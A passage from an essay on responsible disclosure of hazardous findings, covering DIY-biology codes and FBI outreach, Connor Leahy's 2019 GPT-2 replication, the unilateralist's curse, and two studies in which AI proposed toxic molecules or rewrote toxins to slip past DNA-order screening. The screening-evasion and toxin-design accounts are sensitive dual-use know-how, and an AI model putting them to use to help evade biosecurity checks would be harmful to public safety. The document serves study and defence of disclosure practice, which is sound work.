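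This gave some amateurs what most accidental discoverers lack, a named official who already knew they were harmless. You tells of a student group that came to him worried about engineered yeast. The yeast could make the precursors of medicines, and the students feared that a drug cartel might use the same approach to make opioids. This is a single anecdote from the man who ran the programme, but nothing in either code would have led the students to him.

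The FBI also wanted informants. At a workshop in Walnut Creek, California, in June 2012, agents described an imaginary biohacker called Deb, who smuggled castor beans (the source of the poison ricin) into a shared lab and argued aggressively about politics. They told the audience to report anyone like her. Charisius and colleagues, three German journalists who had taken up biohacking, attended the workshop. When someone asked whether the FBI had ever come across such a person, the agent in charge said no.

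Trojok said members reporting each other reminded him of the Stasi, the East German secret police. An FBI spokeswoman told journalists that the bureau was not watching or investigating any biohacker labs. Bobe had joked in 2010 that 30% of the people on the DIYbio mailing list were spammers and the rest were law enforcement. Mehlman and colleagues think the outreach has worked well, but they write that the responsible FBI directorate "continues to monitor" the field. It is hard to see how the bureau could have done outreach without monitoring, since the same agents did both. This matters to an amateur with a dangerous finding because the official best placed to help her might also open a file on her.

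Nobody knows how the relationship would hold up in a crisis. An observer told Vice that it had not yet faced a "triggering event".

### An expert to ask

In January 2013, DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center opened Ask a Biosafety Expert, a free service for people who had no safety officer. Anyone could submit a question online, with or without giving a name. A committee of volunteer professionals, many of them university biosafety officers, discussed it and published a reply. The panel grew from three experts to 14 by early 2014 (Bobe, 2014, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*).

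The panel was slower than its founders had hoped. Charisius and colleagues expected answers within a day or so. A year after the launch, a member of the mailing list asked whether more answers were coming, as he hadn't seen one for a couple of months. Bobe replied that the panel had dealt with six questions in recent weeks.

Some of the people the site was meant for were afraid to use it. In June 2014 a member, Marc Juul, warned on the list that it could set people up "for a visit from the authorities", because it didn't hide who visited it. Another mentioned Kurtz. Bobe answered in the same exchange, preserved as *Free biosafety advice kits for community labs* (2014), that contact details were optional. He liked the idea of a secure anonymous hotline, but he had almost no money and worried about promising anonymity he couldn't deliver. He also pointed out that anonymity makes the advice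 worse, because a safety officer normally knows what the laboratory looks like.

The panel covered disinfection, protective equipment, waste, transport and similar subjects. A question about whether to publish something would have been outside its usual range. According to *How It Works*, approved answers were posted online for everyone to read. This is sensible for a question about disinfection, but for an information hazard it could spread the problem the questioner was trying to contain.

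The *Ask a Biosafety Expert* service eventually closed. Mehlman and colleagues attribute this to the cost of liability insurance. The closure notice, which has the same title, gives no reason, but it invites foundations to get in touch, so money was evidently short. DIYbio.org itself had mostly stopped operating by 2018.

### The handbook and the house rules

In 2020 a group of community lab leaders launched the *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*, a 260-page online document that members could keep updating. It supplies much of the detail missing from "adopt safe practices." According to Mehlman and colleagues, it mainly advises each lab to have at least one person who screens projects, a committee to help, and outside experts to consult when a project is beyond them. This is a small version of a university's review system. The handbook is mostly for shared labs, with some advice for people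 working at home.

The handbook lacks some of the guidance an accidental discoverer would look for first. In 2023 it had no specific safety recommendations for newer gene-editing methods such as CRISPR, which lets people alter DNA cheaply and fairly precisely. It also did not cover whether a member who learns of a rogue experiment should report it to the authorities. Mehlman and colleagues want the movement to make such reporting an ethical duty.

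Individual labs have stricter rules, which they can enforce because they control who gets in. BioCurious requires members to clear every project with its safety group and declare every chemical before bringing it in, and it bans injecting anything into people. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, everyone who works in BioCurious's wet lab must take a safety orientation, whatever their degree. Genspace's directors assess each new member and project, and pass hard cases to a committee of professors and biosafety officers.

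### Injections on camera

The first big public test of the codes came from people who experimented on themselves. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, whose company The Odin sells gene-editing kits to hobbyists, injected himself on a livestream with DNA meant to make his muscles grow, but it didn't work. Around the same time, another man broadcast himself taking a home-made HIV therapy from the start-up Ascendance Biomedical. The Royal Society of Biology's *Focus On* covered that episode. In 2018 a biohacker injected himself live with a supposed treatment for genital herpes.

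The stunts fit the 2011 codes surprisingly well. They were transparent and peaceful, and they certainly involved tinkering. They clearly conflict only with the three-word clause on safety, and perhaps also with the European clause on respect for humans.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reacted first, stating in 2017 that it is illegal to sell gene therapies, or kits for making them, for people to use on themselves without its approval. By early 2023 it had taken no action against any individual. In 2019 California passed a law, prompted by Zayner, requiring gene therapy kits to carry a label warning buyers not to use them on themselves. *MIT Technology Review* found no product on sale that fitted the law's definition.

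The movement's own response is harder to establish. Mehlman and colleagues report that worrying experiments can draw condemnation on its social media pages, but that the only formal penalty is exclusion from labs and events. Exclusion would have done Zayner little harm, since he had his own company and audience. In August 2019 he was still speaking at a biohacking conference in Las Vegas, where he suggested that experimenters working with patients might go to countries with less oversight. The summit's 2019 ethics document includes questions about how members should hold each other accountable, and the handbook's editors advised labs to ignore requests for treatment from desperate patients, decline them kindly or refer the patients to professionals. Both came well after the broadcasts, and it isn't clear how far either was a response to them.

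More people now inject themselves at home, usually with peptides (short chains of amino acids) that the FDA has not approved, at doses they find on internet forums. *DIY biology a risk in the making* treats this as a sign that safety norms weaken as a movement grows beyond trained scientists. It might equally show that the norms never reached these people, since someone who orders a vial online for his health may never have heard of DIYbio or its codes.

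### Whether the codes changed anyone's behaviour

Some evidence favours the codes. Mehlman and colleagues found no reports of dangerous lapses in community labs and judged self-regulation adequate for the time being. The Royal Society of Biology cites the codes as part of a culture of responsibility that outsiders overlook. Members of Open bioLab Graz (2019), in Austria, also used the two codes as a starting point when drafting their own.

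But none of this shows that a code made anybody act differently. No survey from before 2011 exists to compare with the 2013 survey, and Grushkin and colleagues admit that not every hobbyist had signed on. The good safety record has simpler explanations. Most members worked with harmless organisms, in workspaces with rules, and lacked the skill to make anything more dangerous.

The case that the codes were mainly for outsiders is stronger. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how official discussions of the risks of engineered biology kept returning to biohackers, who took up "inordinate amounts of time" although professional laboratories had far greater abilities. A movement under such suspicion needs something to show outsiders. You, who calls his own part in the codes indirect, remembers them as a result of the goodwill at an international FBI conference. This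 can't be quite right, because the bureau held its first international workshop for hobbyists a year after both codes were finished, but it does suggest that the FBI received the codes well. The critic on diyhpl.us argued instead that a code for a mailing list nobody controlled would mislead law enforcement.

The codes themselves probably changed little, and the house rules had more effect on what hobbyists did. Reassurance was still useful, because Bobe and others feared that heavy regulation would drive hobbyists underground, where nobody would see a mistake or hear about a strange result. If the two short lists of principles helped keep the labs open and the FBI friendly, they made it easier for the next person with a worrying finding to come forward, even though they contained no advice on what to do with it.

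### What an AI hobbyist lacks

The potter has no equivalent of the community lab, where an amateur biologist can show an alarming result to the people at the next bench. An online forum is a poor substitute, because asking a large group of strangers whether a finding is safe to publish is nearly the same as publishing it. The DIYbio message board, for example, had 3,300 members in 2013.

She also has no membership to lose. A lab can suspend members who ignore its rules, so people who want to keep their bench have a reason to listen to the safety committee. An AI company can close an account, but that penalty comes from a distant business, and the user can switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model. Zayner's case suggests that peer pressure has little effect on someone who has his own equipment, as nearly every AI hobbyist does.

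Finally, she doesn't know an expert. An American in her position could call an FBI coordinator, since the coordinators deal with chemical weapons as well as biological ones. But no one has introduced them, and she has probably never heard of the coordinator's job. An advice line could give worried finders an expert to ask. Its founders would have to pay for the insurance and, unlike the biosafety panel, keep their answers off the internet.

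## A student copies GPT-2 and decides whether to release it, 2019

The amateur biologists' codes favoured sharing results and gave no advice on when to withhold them. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, had to decide whether to release his copy of GPT-2. He had spent two months building it, so unlike the potter he didn't come across it by accident. But he was an amateur working in his free time without funding, and he asked strangers on the internet to talk him out of publishing.

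### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019. Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs in a row. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI's *Better language models* listed possible misuses of such systems, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. The company published only the smallest version at first and released larger ones over the next nine months, an approach it called staged release.

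GPT-2 was a mild hazard compared with a weapon recipe, and OpenAI wasn't sure it was right to withhold the full model. It called the decision an experiment, which *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) took as a sign that even OpenAI lacked confidence in its concern. Critics called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could already build a copy, but hoped to gain time for a discussion of publishing norms.

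The secrecy around GPT-2 made copying it more appealing to Leahy. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on interviews with AI researchers, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had turned the model into "something magical, something scary". Leahy thought this would put off established researchers. Bostrom had warned in his work on information hazards that secrecy can attract people.

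### An undergraduate's copy

Leahy did most of the work in April and May. In a technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the work took 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He had never used this type of model. OpenAI had published about 80% of the code he needed, by his estimate, and he could collect the training text from public web pages.

The main obstacle was computing power. Leahy had free access to some of Google's chips through a programme for researchers, but they were too weak for the largest model and he had basically given up. Then Google's staff asked for feedback. He told them he was trying to recreate GPT-2 and would need a far bigger machine, and they gave him one. He later valued the computing at around $43,000. Leahy guessed that someone at Google found it funny. Shevlane thinks a commercial motive is more likely, since Google wanted people to train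 large models on its chips rather than Nvidia's.

On 6 June Leahy announced that he would publish the full model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". In a long essay the same day, he argued that living with such models might teach people to cope better with misinformation, and that software for detecting fake text would only lead them to trust a machine instead of their own judgement. He told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed.

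The student's offer covered less than it seemed to, because he had already posted his training code, instructions for building the dataset and a medium-sized model, which he described as the largest GPT-2 model then open to the public. Only the biggest model was still up for discussion, and anyone with enough computing power could have continued the work without him.

### A week of objections

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he posted the essay. By the next day he was talking by video with Jack Clark, who ran the company's policy team, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy also learned that the company had debated its decision more than he had realised. He softened some of his views but still meant to publish his model.

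Buck Shlegeris persuaded Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2. Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. He began by conceding much of Leahy's case, including that releasing GPT-2 probably wouldn't do much direct harm. He was concerned about later and far more powerful systems, whose developers would need time to make them safe and should not feel pressed to rush them out. OpenAI's delay was an early attempt to make such caution normal. Leahy agreed at once, and he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

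On 13 June Leahy published *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, announcing that he would not release the model. He wrote that researchers compete to publish first and that those who delay for safety risk ridicule, which leads to a race to the bottom. He argued that the community should respect other people's safety concerns even when those concerns turn out to be wrong. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

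This reason for withholding something is unusual because it applies even if the thing is harmless. It suited Leahy, who could not decide how dangerous GPT-2 was. But the same reasoning would justify withholding any harmless work that a large company was nervous about, and the benefit depends on others noticing and following the example.

### How strong the model really was

Leahy's model was much weaker than he had believed. In an *Addendum* published the same day, he gave its results on three standard tests on which a lower score is better. His copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29, compared with 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 for GPT-2. He thought his model was probably less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February.

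He admitted several beginner's errors. He had let his training text mix with his test text, so the model had already seen some of the answers. He had used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. The samples he posted came from a version about halfway through training. He had assumed his model was as good as OpenAI's mostly because he had as much hardware and had written code as close to its paper as he could. He wrote that he "got cold feet" when he realised what he might have, and acted rashly.

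Leahy had a real model but overestimated its power, unlike finders who report hazards that don't exist. An amateur can easily make this mistake because the people who could correct it usually work for the developer. OpenAI helped Leahy compare his model with GPT-2 within a week. If he had asked for that help before posting, he would have known that he had little to release.

By then other people were drawing conclusions from Leahy's announcement. Rowan Zellers, a University of Washington researcher who had led work on Grover, a similar model, shared Leahy's essay and argued that staged release looked bad if an undergraduate could copy GPT-2. He told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and that his main mistake was using too little data.

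Leahy withheld even a weak model because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one, and because releasing it would undermine what he had just written about trust.

### The copy from Brown University

Ten weeks later two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a working copy online. According to Shevlane, it performed slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than the second largest, which OpenAI had already released.

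In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues defended the decision to release on two grounds. Two master's students with no experience of language models had replicated GPT-2 for about $50,000 of computing, so many others could too. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text, so defenders needed one. Zellers similarly told Shevlane that holding models back leaves researchers with no answer when an adversary builds a better one. His own team had at first shared its largest model only with researchers who emailed him, though he vetted them mostly by looking up their names online.

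Google also supplied the Brown students' computing power. According to Gokaslan, the company's staff were happy to help but asked the pair to release the model quietly because Leahy's announcement had drawn too much attention.

OpenAI released its own largest model in November. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Readers in a survey gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan, but an employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the model.

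Shevlane calls staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model away from malicious users for four to seven months. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's timetable, and Nvidia withheld a larger model to avoid bad publicity, according to the same OpenAI employee. Companies have lawyers, press officers and managers who can block a release. Universities have much less power over what their researchers publish, and nobody could have ordered Leahy to stop.

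The Brown release was probably reasonable, because OpenAI had already published a model nearly as convincing and no serious harm had come to light. Leahy's restraint also looks reasonable as a courtesy to people who were trying to be careful, but it protected nobody, because his model was too weak to matter. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) records both decisions without calling either wrong.

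### Reasons or status

People following the story online argued over why Leahy had backed down. One sceptic thought he did so because important people had made him feel valued. Leahy's essay dwelt on his personality and his expectation that nobody would notice him, but well-known researchers then took him seriously. The sceptic guessed that Leahy would have released the model out of spite if anonymous strangers had made the same arguments with insults. Refusing to publish was also the most dignified way to remain part of history once the model turned out to be a failure.

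A defender answered that an hour with friendly staff from a famous company hadn't changed Leahy's decision, which would be strange if he mainly wanted their approval. Leahy had also replied at length to people who were rude to him, and the argument that persuaded him was a subtle one he had not considered. Leahy added that learning of his failure had at first made him keener to publish, apologise and be done with it. He called his eventual decision mostly symbolic, a signal of good faith for when somebody succeeded.

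The sceptic then made a narrower and plausible claim, that respect had not replaced the arguments but Leahy would not have listened to them without it. The evidence that status mattered to him is strongest at the start, since Leahy admitted that the forbidden model attracted him because it would get attention. People who post jailbreaks for an audience presumably feel something similar. The evidence is weaker at the end, although not wanting to be the "famous case" is a concern about reputation as well as an argument about norms, and he may not have been able to separate the two himself. A developer doesn't need to separate them either. OpenAI talked politely with Leahy for about an hour, which kept him in the conversation long enough to hear the argument that persuaded him.

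The same people disagreed over whether Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately first. One commenter thought it would clearly have been more cooperative to email the company, wait two or three days for an answer, warn it that he would go public, and wait again. The defender replied that a private exchange would have failed, because Shlegeris, not OpenAI, persuaded Leahy. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have got in touch without the public post. The commenter objected that Leahy couldn't have known this beforehand, and that he could still have gone public if the emails failed.

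The Brown students' experience gives some support to the pessimists about private email. They wrote to GPT-2's authors several times and got no reply. But they were asking for technical advice and never told the policy team that they planned to release a model. Leahy got a call within a day, but his email was backed by both a deadline and a public essay, so nobody can tell which of these prompted the call.

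Writing first would still have been better, since it would have delayed him by a week at most and might have revealed how weak his model was. Going public was unusually safe in his case, because GPT-2's existence was already public knowledge and he could invite a debate about the model without releasing it. The potter could not publicly debate a weapon recipe without drawing attention to it.

### The unilateralist's curse

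Many people could have copied GPT-2 in 2019, and any one of them could have made a copy public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this kind of situation. Each person wants what is best for everyone and acts on her own estimate of whether the step would do good. The most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, so the group acts too often even though its members are not biased on average.

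The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a release would be harmful, that N people could each make it, and that each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 people, none of them careless or malicious, each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release the model, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The chance is 5% with one person and about 92% with 50.

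The paper derives p from a slightly fuller model, in which each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. p is the chance that the error is large enough to make a harmful action look good. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16%, and the chance that at least one of four people makes the mistake is about 50%.

The formula assumes that people make their errors independently. If all 20 have read the same misleading article, their errors overlap and the chance of a release falls back towards 5%. The formula also assumes that the release is harmful, which is doubtful for GPT-2, so the curse doesn't show that the Brown students were wrong. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that existing institutions catch many errors of this kind. For example, a researcher can safely pass on a doubtful drug molecule because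 years of testing will follow. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small risks of enormous harm, and he says future AI fits all three.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to do this.

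The most obvious approach is to compare evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which is roughly what Leahy did. With an information hazard, a finder can't discuss the evidence as freely and often doesn't know who else has found the same thing.

A person can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting the others. Her decision matters only if everyone else has chosen to hold back, so she should consider what she can infer about her own judgement from their restraint. In one version of the model, a group of four does best if each member acts only when her estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people can reason this way in practice.

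*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers 15 people who each judge correctly 75% of the time whether a paper is safe to publish, where releasing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a safe one. If each person follows only their own judgment, the chance that a harmful paper comes out is about 99%. If they all consider what the others' silence suggests about the paper, a person who thinks it is safe should still publish it only about 15% of the time. The chance of a harmful release then falls to about 43%, which is still high. If they hold a majority vote, it falls below 2%.

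The remaining approach is to let somebody else decide. People can keep their own opinions but follow the law, an established custom or a vote. Someone who cannot reach the others can imagine how they would vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, although that person could still make mistakes.

Leahy thought that most of the people who wrote to him wanted the model released. Not all of them were able to build such a model, since they included cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a commenter from a Spanish website about pregnancy. He decided to withhold it because the best argument he heard was against release.

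### When deference silences a warning

The principle has an obvious drawback, which Bostrom and colleagues raise. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to the documents presumably thought nobody should leak them. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among his peers, he would have kept quiet.

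"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies to the objection that some leaks and rebellions turned out well. History may remember those and forget the failures. The imaginary electorate could include the public, which might have voted for Ellsberg to leak the Pentagon Papers. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse helped them by countering that deference, while scientists, who now win prizes for originality, may need more restraint.

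*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against a general rule of deference because it would add to the pressure people already face to conform, from loyalty to friends to lost funding and imprisonment. It argues that anyone who wants a person to hold back should point to a specific harm. The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, so it disagrees less with Bostrom and colleagues about dangerous findings than about most subjects. In a comment, a reader suggests thinking independently and acting together as a compromise.

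An amateur discoverer can avoid much of the conflict by treating warning and publishing as separate decisions. The curse makes publishing dangerous, but the same arithmetic favours reporting a flaw privately to the developer. If 20 people notice the flaw and each has only a 10% chance of reporting it, the developer still has an 88% chance of hearing about it. Deferring to others makes less sense for the fact that something is wrong than for the harmful details, especially when the only people she could defer to would prefer not to hear it. Ellsberg's case remains hard because he had to publish the documents themselves to make his point.

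### What a copy costs now

In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent about three hours and roughly $73 training a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), he estimated that GPT-2 originally cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train. The cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. By early February the fastest run on the leaderboard of Karpathy's project, *nanochat*, took 2.76 hours.

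At that rate, a model that costs $1 million to train today would cost $1,000 in about seven and a half years. Keeping a model secret therefore delays copying, and the length of the delay depends on what a copy costs and who is willing to pay. Google paid for Leahy's copy in 2019. GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, took at least ten times as much computing, which put it beyond the reach of a student with a few free chips. Yet a volunteer group, EleutherAI, soon set out to build a model of that size and give it away. Leahy became one of its leading members, so his 2019 views about trust did not make him a lasting opponent of releasing copies.

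Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time. OpenAI spent its nine months studying misuse and building a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which it judged too unreliable to use alone. In a retrospective essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark thought that well-founded forecasts of harm from AI do come true eventually, but that people are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. OpenAI's warning had come early. A jailbreak or a weapon recipe leaves much less room for misjudging the timing, because it can be copied for free and the delay ends as soon as one person posts it.

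## Two research teams report chemical and biological hazards made with AI

Leahy posted his question about GPT-2 publicly because he knew few people who could answer it. Two professional teams with more alarming findings had experts and officials to ask. In 2021 scientists at a small drug company found that their software could propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules within hours, and they published a warning the following March. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI could disguise orders for dangerous DNA, and they told very few people until the manufacturers had a fix. Both teams were preparing for meetings about misuse and searched for hazards on purpose, so they weren't accidental discoverers like the potter. But they also had to decide whom to tell and how much to publish.

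### Forty thousand molecules

The drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, works from a few small laboratories at a university in Raleigh, North Carolina. *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024) lists more than 20 grants since 2016, worth about $21.2 million in total, a small sum for the drug industry.

Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the weapons treaties. Its organisers invited the company to talk about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, report that the company's scientists had never considered the subject. The scientists were vaguely aware of worries about germs and poisons but thought these did not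 concern people who worked on computers, and in hindsight they called themselves naive.

Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, soon thought of setting the company's software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The software proposed 40,000 in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many unfamiliar molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

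The figure of 40,000 counts molecules whose computer-predicted scores were above a threshold the team had set. Nobody made or tested any of them, and the team didn't check whether anyone could.

The team consulted others mainly through the conference. When Ekins presented the result there, "you could almost hear a pin drop", he told WRAL TechWire, and much discussion followed. Two outside weapons specialists, Filippa Lentzos of the war studies department at King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, which belongs to the Swiss defence ministry, joined the paper as co-authors and worked on the manuscript before it was published.

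### Warning or advertisement

The paper described the idea and how quickly it had worked, but left out the new toxic structures. David Relman, a Stanford researcher, said in the NPR report *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures* (Michigan Public, 2025) that the team thought the structures far too dangerous to publish and meant the paper as a warning. The team hoped to give other companies that use AI to find drugs "a wake-up call", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*.

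The argument for calling the paper an advertisement is that it also gave the idea to everyone else. Someone who wanted a new poison might never have thought of using drug-discovery software before the study came out in March 2022 and went viral. In Bostrom's terms, the team kept the data hazard small but created an idea hazard, and the publicity added an attention hazard.

The scientists' own experience supports both sides. They had worked with this kind of software for years without thinking of misuse, so their competitors probably hadn't thought of it either and needed the warning. By the same reasoning, malicious people may not have thought of it. I don't think the two arguments are equally strong, though, because Ekins and Urbina had the idea soon after somebody asked them one question.

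 An idea that comes so easily was unlikely to stay secret for long, and companies cannot guard software they believe to be harmless.

Another objection is that a would-be poisoner who has designed a molecule must still obtain the ingredients, make the substance and survive the attempt. He could also skip the design step by choosing a nerve agent known for decades. Both points make the paper less dangerous, but also less important as a warning. Urbina and colleagues partly answered the objection by pointing out that governments do little to regulate companies that make chemicals to order. That is a good reason to worry, but it suggests that those companies need tighter rules more urgently than makers of drug-discovery software do.

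The team was probably right to publish, because no single company could fix the problem and a private warning to the hundreds of firms using similar software would have leaked. A drier paper, without the molecule count or the six-hour figure, might have attracted fewer reporters, but perhaps also fewer of the companies it was meant for. The team published a one-page follow-up, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), that July, and Ekins was still briefing a US government seminar on the subject in 2024. It is less clear whether drug companies changed how they guard their models.

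### A gap in DNA screening

The Microsoft team found a fixable weakness in how DNA orders are screened. A laboratory that wants to study a protein usually orders its DNA from a manufacturer, which checks the customer and uses software to look for similarities to known toxins and viruses. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop in autumn 2023. He and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, found that freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that the software no longer recognised it, though the toxin might still work. They named the work the Paraphrase Project.

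They disclosed the problem in stages, which Horvitz, Wittmann and two of their partners went through on a Microsoft Research podcast.

1. Two manufacturers, October 2023. Horvitz approached the leaders of Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies and asked whether their screening could detect thousands of rewritten versions of ricin. The versions passed through unnoticed. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), from MIT's student newspaper, gives the number of companies as four, which is how many took part in the full study.

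2. Trusted contacts, including the White House. Horvitz and Wittmann wrote an internal report, which Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, dates to 27 October, and showed it to a few people. Greg McKelvey, a government biosecurity official, came to the workshop with the paper in his hand and told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it. A White House biosecurity lead called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a security term for a weakness that defenders don't yet know about.

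3. Security specialists and the makers of screening software. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's head of security, Charlie Bell, and borrowed the emergency-response procedure used for software flaws, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The group grew to include Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, whose own screening program had missed nearly all of 10,000 altered versions of a toxin. Beal wanted to know whom they could safely tell. They decided that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include.

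4. The repair. Wittmann remembers that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* instead describes ten months of confidential work. The two figures fit together if the quick patch dealt with ricin and the team spent the remaining months testing and improving it on other proteins, which is roughly how Wittmann tells the story.

5. The rest of the industry, around July 2024. The team told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group that now has more than 40 companies and organisations, about the weakness and where to get the updated software. A manufacturer that used some other screening program may have remained exposed until then.

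6. The public, December 2024. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, described the problem and the repair in a preprint, a paper released before peer review. They left out much of the data.

7. The full paper, October 2025. According to The Tech, the journal *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce. Horvitz recalls that reviewers asked for sensitive details the team had withheld. *Science* published the paper after the team arranged controlled access to those details.

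Wittmann estimates that the team spent one and a half to two years deciding what to publish and how, far longer than it took to find the problem or write the first draft.

### What the patches caught

The full study covered roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Before the patches, the tools' detection rates varied widely. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the altered versions, and that detection of altered ricin fell to zero in some cases.

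Afterwards, the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that were more likely to work, according to computer predictions. Science News and others reported this as a miss rate of about 3%, but that figure does not cover every design. eWeek gives an average detection rate of 72% across all the designs. This lower figure is less worrying because many of the missed designs probably would not have worked, and software that flagged everything unusual would delay a lot of legitimate research.

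Nobody knows how many of the designs would have been toxic, since the team made none of them. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who had served on the NSABB, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important reality check but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested harmless proteins instead. They found that a redesigned protein could have nearly the right predicted shape and still not work. They concluded that the AI tools of the time could not reliably keep a protein working while hiding it from the screening software.

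There may also be few people trying. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the industry consortium, told NPR that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. This is reassuring about clumsy attempts, but the figure includes only orders that somebody noticed, and the Microsoft team was worried about orders that would go undetected.

The patches have held up fairly well since. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on four providers' software and published the results in July in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the patched tools did well without further changes, and the other two providers needed different versions to improve their results. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, an independent review, places more emphasis on how much the tools still differ. Wittmann and colleagues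 expect sequence-based screening to fail if AI becomes able to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Catching those would require software that predicts what a protein does, and none is ready for use. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months. The AI tools covered in the *Science* paper were already two years old when it came out.

### Who may see the withheld data

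Some experts told the team that nobody could build defences without the details, and others that the details should never circulate. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit, told the podcast that they settled the question by asking how much each item would add to what an attacker could already do with the free tools. This allowed them to publish much more in *Science* than in the preprint.

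IBBIS holds the remaining material in three tiers:

- the altered protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software flagged
- the computer code for repeating the study

An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply. It can release material to everyone once the risk has fallen. Another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed, and Microsoft paid for an endowment intended to keep the system running permanently.

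Nobody had managed this for the bird flu papers. Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally accept tiered access for an information hazard. IBBIS also holds the data from the July 2026 study, and Alexanian said in 2025 that other researchers were discussing similar arrangements for their findings. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) extends the idea to AI tools, basing access on how risky a tool is and who wants to use it.

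A confidentiality agreement won't stop a dishonest applicant from leaking the data, and a skilled team could rebuild much of the material from public tools. Controlled access is therefore useful mainly for obstructing people who want to do harm but lack the skill to repeat the work.

It's unclear how an amateur applicant would fare. Horvitz described the system as restricting access to legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Alexanian was more welcoming. She said that IBBIS looks for reasons to exclude people rather than to admit them, and that someone without an institution can explain why.

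### Where a lone finder could have gone

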